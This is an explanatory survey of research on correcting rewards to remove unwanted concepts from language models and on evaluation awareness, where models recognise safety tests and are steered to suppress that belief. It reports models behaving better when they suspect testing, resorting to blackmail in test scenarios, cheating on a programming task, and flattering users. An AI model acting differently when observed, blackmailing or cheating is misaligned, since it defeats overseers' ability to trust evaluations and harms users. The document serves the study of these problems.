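Once a developer has found an unwanted concept, the aim is to make something other than the model's own learning account for it. Bhalla and colleagues call this explaining the concept away. Its most direct form corrects the reward:

r' = r − λs

Here r is the original reward for an answer, s is a score for how strongly the answer expresses the concept, and λ sets the size of the correction. The score can come from an SAE feature, a probe or the answer's position along a direction.

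Suppose a plain answer gets 3 points for usefulness, while a less useful answer gets 2 points for usefulness and 2 more for bold text. The less useful answer has the higher reward, 4 to 3. If s is 1 for bold text and 0 otherwise, setting λ to 2 lowers the less useful answer's reward to 2, so the plain answer now has the higher reward.

The effect on the model follows from a standard result. If training maximises the reward with a penalty for moving away from the original model, the best possible solution is

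new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 1 and two answers that were equally likely at the start, the original rewards make the bold answer e^(4 − 3), or 2.7, times as likely as the plain one. The corrected rewards make the plain answer 2.7 times as likely as the bold one. Setting λ to 5 would instead make the plain answer about 55 times as likely, so the developer would have taught the model to avoid bold text. A negative λ rewards the concept.

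Of the other three methods, steering adds the concept to the model's activations during training, as in preventative steering. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction such as "use bold text" to the prompts during training only, so the model can treat the formatting as something the user requested. Data filtering removes or downweights the examples, or just the words, that express the concept.

Inoculation reduced misaligned answers from 4.75% to zero when Drake and Eberstadt used training prompts that described the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise. This closely resembles the security-course control in the original experiment, where the prompt also gave the model an innocent explanation for the flaws.

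### Planted traits and real preferences

Bhalla and colleagues first tested the four methods on five traits they had planted in Llama-3.1-8B: cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence, avoidance of conflict and a habit of mentioning goblins. To plant each trait, they rewrote the responses to 5% of the prompts in the initial fine-tuning data, then made the preferred answer show the trait for 5% of the prompts in the preference data. These changes were enough to make the model mention goblins in half of its answers on one set of test prompts.

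All four methods reduced the planted traits. Removing individual words was less reliable than the other methods for broad traits such as cheerfulness, which can affect a whole answer without depending on any one word. It was better suited to narrow traits such as mentioning goblins.

The Dolci data were harder because the unwanted concepts were mixed with others. In one experiment, the researchers tried to reduce bold text, emojis, tables, horizontal rules and long dashes one at a time. Reward correction and word filtering worked best overall and usually lowered accuracy only slightly, but reducing one kind of formatting often reduced the others too. Corrections based on SAE features were more selective but weaker. An SAE may have separate features for bold text in different contexts, so correcting only some of them leaves the rest unchanged.

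Training on Dolci had weakened the models' refusals of harmful requests, and reward correction was also the most consistent way to restore them. Across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, it generally increased these refusals without making the models refuse more harmless requests. Inoculation prompting did not consistently improve the results.

The researchers first tried to strengthen refusals by steering while the model processed preferred answers. This worked poorly, and the refusal direction had less effect on the model after training. They suspect that training compensated for the edit, much as in the medical-advice experiment. Steering towards refusal on the rejected answers worked better. It supplied the refusals that the data trained the model to avoid, so training put less pressure on the model to suppress them.

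The methods struggled most with behaviours that appeared only in particular contexts. On average, the best method reduced flattery about physics, questionable fan fiction, benchmark recognition and invented links, but the reduction was statistically reliable only for invented links. The model wrote more questionable fan fiction after preference training even when such examples were filtered out of the preference data. The earlier fine-tuning data contained many more of them, and other preference examples may have strengthened what the model had already learned.

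A stronger correction did not solve the problem for sycophancy either. The model was already highly sycophantic before preference training, and increasing λ only brought sycophancy back to about that level. Very large values of λ reduced accuracy without making the model less sycophantic.

### Correcting one bias and strengthening another

A correction can also succeed on its target and make the model worse. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with reinforcement learning. A second network, the reward model, scored its answers. Such networks often favour long answers, so the researchers subtracted a penalty for length:

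r' = r − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

This is the same correction as before, with length as the concept. They used λ values of 0, 4 and 8 and repeated each run four times.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUC for separating right from wrong answers by confidence | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open factual questions | 56% | 41% |

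The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also became more confident and less accurate on TriviaQA. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only that and answer length would have judged the correction a success. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty probably caused both changes.

The paper's simplest mathematical case shows how this can happen. Each answer has a length, a confidence and a quality, measured on scales where the starting model averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Only quality matters to the user, but the reward model gives a points per unit of length, b per unit of confidence and w per unit of quality. In the starting model's answers, length has a correlation of ρ with confidence and σ with quality, while confidence and quality are unrelated. If the values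 follow a bell curve, training gives

average length = (a + ρb + σw)/β

average confidence = (ρa + b)/β

average quality = (σa + w)/β

Suppose a = 2 and b, w and β are all 1. Longer answers tend to be less confident (ρ = −0.5) and slightly better (σ = 0.3). The developer then removes the reward for length by setting a to 0.

| Average after training | Length rewarded | Length correction applied |
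|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.8 | −0.2 |
| Confidence | 0 | 1.0 |
| Quality | 1.6 | 1.0 |

The reward for confidence is 1 point per unit in both columns. Before the correction, the reward for length cancelled out the reward for confidence by favouring long, cautious answers. Removing the reward for length lets the other take effect. Quality falls because longer answers were also slightly better.

The sign of the correlation determines whether the other feature increases or decreases. If ρ were positive, correcting length would also reduce confidence. A positive correlation may explain why reducing bold text also reduced tables and emojis in the Dolci experiment, since answers with one kind of formatting often have the others. That experiment measured formatting and accuracy, so it would not have detected a shift towards confidence.

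Lamparth and colleagues also prove that tests on a fixed set of answers cannot reliably tell a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. In the example, ρ and σ describe the starting model's answers, so the same corrected reward could improve one model and harm another while scoring the fixed test set identically.

They found the problem in published methods too. One method cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across a test set, but this pooled figure didn't show that the method had overcorrected. When they compared answers to the same prompt, four leading reward models now favoured shorter answers, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before the correction.

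A better test is to train a model on the corrected reward, or use that reward to select the best of many answers, and then examine the resulting answers. Of the 30 published works that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed, 12 tested such answers and reported an improvement, but none tracked enough other features to rule out substitution. The researchers recommend measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy, with two or more starting models. These measurements would have revealed the overconfidence caused by the length penalty, but a correction could still strengthen a bias that nobody measures.

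## Removing a model's belief that it is being tested

Before developers release a model, they test whether it will deceive users, sabotage work or help with crimes. The results are useful only if the model behaves the same way after release. It may not if it has evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise that it is being tested. The consideration to remove is therefore the model's belief that it is in a test. "Belief" here means only an internal signal that separates tests from real use and can change the output.

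Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and in 1% of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 90% of the tests, the developer will measure a rate of

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%

After release, when the model rarely suspects a test, the rate will be close to 10%.

Evaluation awareness has already made some results unusable. Anthropic withheld full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios that tempt a model to commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for financial crimes. In an explanation quoted by Simon Willison, Anthropic said the model often wrote that it was in a test, so the company did not trust its answers to show how it would behave in real situations of that kind. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment for the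 same reason.

Evaluators can edit a model during a test to try to suppress its belief that it is being tested. They leave the released model unedited. The edit succeeds if the model behaves in the test as it would in use, even if it behaves worse than it would without the edit.

### A model with a planted difference

Hua and colleagues tried to remove a model's belief that it was being tested in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025). They first trained a 49-billion-parameter open model from Nvidia's Nemotron family to behave differently in tests, in a harmless way. The model added type hints (notes stating what kind of data each part of a program handles) to its Python code in tests, but mostly left them out in deployment.

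The researchers first trained the model on documents that described it as writing type hints only during evaluation. In the documents, the name of a fictional evaluator always signaled a test. The researchers then had the model write code in test settings and trained it further on answers that contained type hints.

The steering direction comes from pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they suggest deployment or a test. In one pair, the prompts begin "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". Heidari and colleagues, who rebuilt the direction for other models, describe it as the average difference in last-token activations across 16 such pairs, pointing from test to deployment.

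Hua and colleagues computed the direction from the original model, before the extra training, so it could contain nothing about the planted habit or the fictional evaluator. Steering with it still made the trained model write code as it did in deployment, even when the cue was present. Telling the model in the prompt that it was deployed did not work, because the model had learned that the cue always meant a test.

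Like the planted rules in *Pando*, the planted difference lets researchers check the result. In an ordinary safety test, if steering increases misbehaviour, it may have revealed how the model acts when it doesn't believe it is being tested, or it may have damaged the model's judgement. Here the researchers can distinguish the two. Suppose the model writes type hints in 80% of tests and 10% of deployment tasks. An edit that lowers the test rate to about 10% has reproduced the deployment behaviour. If the rate drops to zero, the edit has probably interfered with type hints themselves, which the researchers could confirm by also steering the model on deployment tasks.

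The experiment is easier than a real evaluation in one respect, because the documents stated the rule in plain words and the model may have learned it as an explicit belief about tests. A difference in behavior that emerges during ordinary training might depend on many weak cues, and a single direction might miss most of them.

A direction from an earlier version of a model seems usable if the version is not too early. Heidari and colleagues computed the direction at four training stages of Olmo 3, an open model family. It changed little after the first stage of post-training, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998 between stages (1 means the same direction). The similarity between these post-training directions and the one in the base model, before any post-training, was only 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger one.

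### Suppressing the signal in Claude

Anthropic has used similar edits on its own models. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that features for "fake or suspicious content" and for "rationalism and AI safety" grew stronger during Claude Sonnet 4.5's training. These features were also active when the model read emails designed to lure it into blackmail. When researchers suppressed such features, the model wrote much less about being tested, and in some cases it misbehaved more.

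In the alignment tests for Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the unedited model's rate of misbehaviour had dropped to zero. Suppressing the model's internal signal that it was being tested raised the rate to roughly 8%. This suggests that the unedited model behaved well partly because it recognised the tests. The scenarios are extreme, so the 8% figure is a poor guide to how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use.

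People disagree about how much of the improvement over earlier models depended on the model recognizing tests. The blogger thezvi argues in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that test recognition was not the main cause, because the model also improved on tests that give it so little context that it could face an identical situation in deployment. This argument is persuasive for short, ordinary requests, but it doesn't cover the elaborate scenarios about blackmail and murder.

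### Controls made from random and unrelated directions

An increase from zero to 8% could also come from the disturbance that any edit causes. The usual control is to steer the model by the same amount along a direction unrelated to testing.

A team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, found that this control can undermine the result. They repeated the method from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 on GLM-5, an open model, in a blackmail scenario. They steered at all layers at once and checked that the model could still do mathematics and use software tools. According to gentic.news, directions computed from unrelated pairs of prompts changed the model's behaviour as much as the directions designed to suppress evaluation awareness.

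Suppose a model resorts to blackmail in 2% of runs. Steering it away from the belief that it is being tested raises the rate to 10%, and steering it along unrelated directions raises the rate to an average of 9%. The evaluator can then attribute at most about 1 point of the 8-point increase to the belief. If the unrelated directions had left the rate at 2%, the whole increase would be a plausible estimate of the belief's effect.

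A random direction is often too weak a control. Ong and colleagues found that random directions barely affected their models, although directions for one behaviour also changed many others. A difference between two real prompts probably lies along directions that later layers respond to, whereas a random direction spreads the change over thousands of activations, most of which have little effect. An evaluator should therefore compare the edit with several directions from unrelated prompts, scaled to the same length.

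A smaller experiment shows how comparing against a random direction can look reassuring. *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment*, a post from September 2026, reports that steering a model between the ideas of an automated grader and a human evaluator changed its misbehaviour. When a commenter repeated the experiment with personality questions, steering towards automated grading raised the model's power-seeking score from 19 to 33, while steering in a random direction raised it only to 24.

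The commenter then split the direction into two parts. The part about who does the evaluating raised the score to 42, and the part about the grading criterion lowered it to 13. Comparison with the random control could show that the original direction was unusual, but not which idea in it caused the change. The commenter suggests that the word "human" has other associations, so moving away from it might make a model less humane for reasons unrelated to evaluation.

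### Suspicion, fiction and puzzles

The same problem affects the features that Anthropic suppressed. A model may represent an email as suspicious because it looks like part of a test or because it looks like fraud. Suppose an assistant receives a message offering damaging information about a manager. In real use, suspicion might lead it to ignore or report the message. If the evaluator suppresses suspicion and the assistant then uses the information for blackmail, the test has removed a safeguard that would have operated after release, and the measured blackmail rate would overstate the danger.

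Suppression can also err in the other direction, because recognising an artificial situation doesn't always improve behaviour. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other*, an essay on evaluation awareness, contrasts two findings. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that a model's reasoning about being evaluated reduced its covert actions. In 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind found that the effect on Gemini depended on what the model thought the scenario was for. When it thought the scenario was a puzzle or a hacking contest, it took more unethical actions, and in one case it reasoned that blackmail was the puzzle's intended solution.

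If a model misbehaves because it treats an artificial scenario as a puzzle, suppressing the idea that the scenario is artificial could lower the rate of misbehaviour. The lower rate might be more accurate, since the model would not treat a real office as a puzzle. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) steered models towards and away from awareness of being tested, and the effect on their compliance with harmful requests differed between models in both size and direction. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the result with test awareness suppressed is the worst case.

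These mixtures are hard to avoid because safety tests often look artificial. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to separate tests from deployment in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. The probes also correctly classified existing safety tests. However, a probe may be responding partly to the style of the prompts. Heidari and colleagues cite Devbunova (2026), who warns that the format of test prompts can account for some evidence of this kind.

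### What the 2026 system cards measure

Later Claude models recognise tests more often. In a system card from June 2026, Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 wrote about being tested significantly more than earlier models, and that its internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use. This has had only modest effects on its behaviour so far, so the model may encode the difference clearly but make little use of it.

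For its newest models, Anthropic has a judge read evidence from the model's internals and score whether the model treats the situation as a test and lets this shape a substantive choice. The forum user cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, collects the results:

| Model | Audit transcripts in which awareness shaped a choice |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
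| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

As cheema points out, the system card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, the 43% figure is compatible with a very wide range of misbehaviour rates for an unaware model. Suppose the model misbehaved in 2 of 100 transcripts, and awareness shaped a choice in 43. If every one of those choices would otherwise have been harmful, an unaware model would have misbehaved in up to 45 transcripts. If awareness had caused both of the harmful choices and prevented none, the number would have been zero. Both extremes are unlikely, but we can't narrow the range using the 43% figure alone.

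OpenAI's published evidence also doesn't establish what GPT-6 Astra would have done if it had not recognised that it was being tested. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on what OpenAI calls verbalized metagaming, in which a model reasons in writing about how it will be graded or rewarded. OpenAI cautions that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability and that readers should consider it alongside the findings on evaluation awareness. According to Forkast, Apollo Research found signs of awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples when the model was set to reason at length, but this figure only measures how common the problem is.

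### Less talk of testing

Checking whether the model still writes about being tested is the easiest way to judge a suppression edit, but a poor one, because models can give false accounts of their decisions and often leave out what influenced them.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe its activations in words and another copy to rebuild the activations from the description. A better reconstruction requires a description that carries more information. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The training doesn't explicitly require the descriptions to be faithful, so the researchers checked these cases with other methods.

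Heidari and colleagues measured how closely models' internal awareness of being tested correlates with their talk of testing. In all six open models they studied, at least one layer distinguished test prompts from ordinary conversations with an AUC above 0.7. They then gave the models 1,000 prompts from an honesty test. Another language model scored three answers to each prompt from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (strategic adaptation to the test).

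At least 93.9% of each model's answers scored 0 for talk of testing. The correlation between this score and a prompt's position along the test direction never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models it was no higher than the best result for random directions. All the prompts came from a test, so this finding concerns differences between more and less test-like prompts. Even so, an evaluator can't conclude from a model's silence about testing that the internal signal is weak.

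Steering could nevertheless change how much the models talked about being tested. Pushing activations towards the test side raised the average score by up to 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in the smaller Olmo model and 0.2 in the larger one. Pushing them towards deployment did not consistently lower the score, because it was already close to zero. Strong steering also made one model return empty answers. The study measured only what the models said about being tested, so it can't show whether any of these edits changed how honestly they behaved.

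A model may also represent the belief in more than one place. In the Nemotron model, the direction separated tests from conversations at the last token only in the first few layers, but when the researchers averaged over all the tokens in the prompt, it separated them in the middle layers as well. If one copy of the signal feeds the written reasoning and another feeds the choice of action, suppressing the first would remove all mention of testing, but the model would still behave well because it believed it was being tested. The evaluator might then trust the low rate of misbehaviour more than before the edit.

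Prompts can cause the same confusion. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that most of the open models it examined almost never mentioned testing, and that removing instructions to reflect on their own thinking eliminated awareness even in capable models. Without such an instruction, a model might have less reason to write down what it has recognised. The problem may grow as models gain control over their written reasoning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the model as among the company's most capable at controlling its written reasoning, which Anthropic takes as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor.

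A counterfactual pair measures the effect on behaviour without relying on what the model writes. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum user peralice (2026) gave Claude models a programming task that tempts them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line lowered Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days and used one task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

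The same pair could test a steering edit. If the edit removes the influence of the belief, adding the line should no longer change how often the model cheats. Fable 5.2's cheating rate with the line should rise from 7% towards 34%, and possibly further if the model sometimes suspected a test without being told. If the model stopped mentioning benchmarks but still cheated 7% of the time, the edit would have changed only what the model says.
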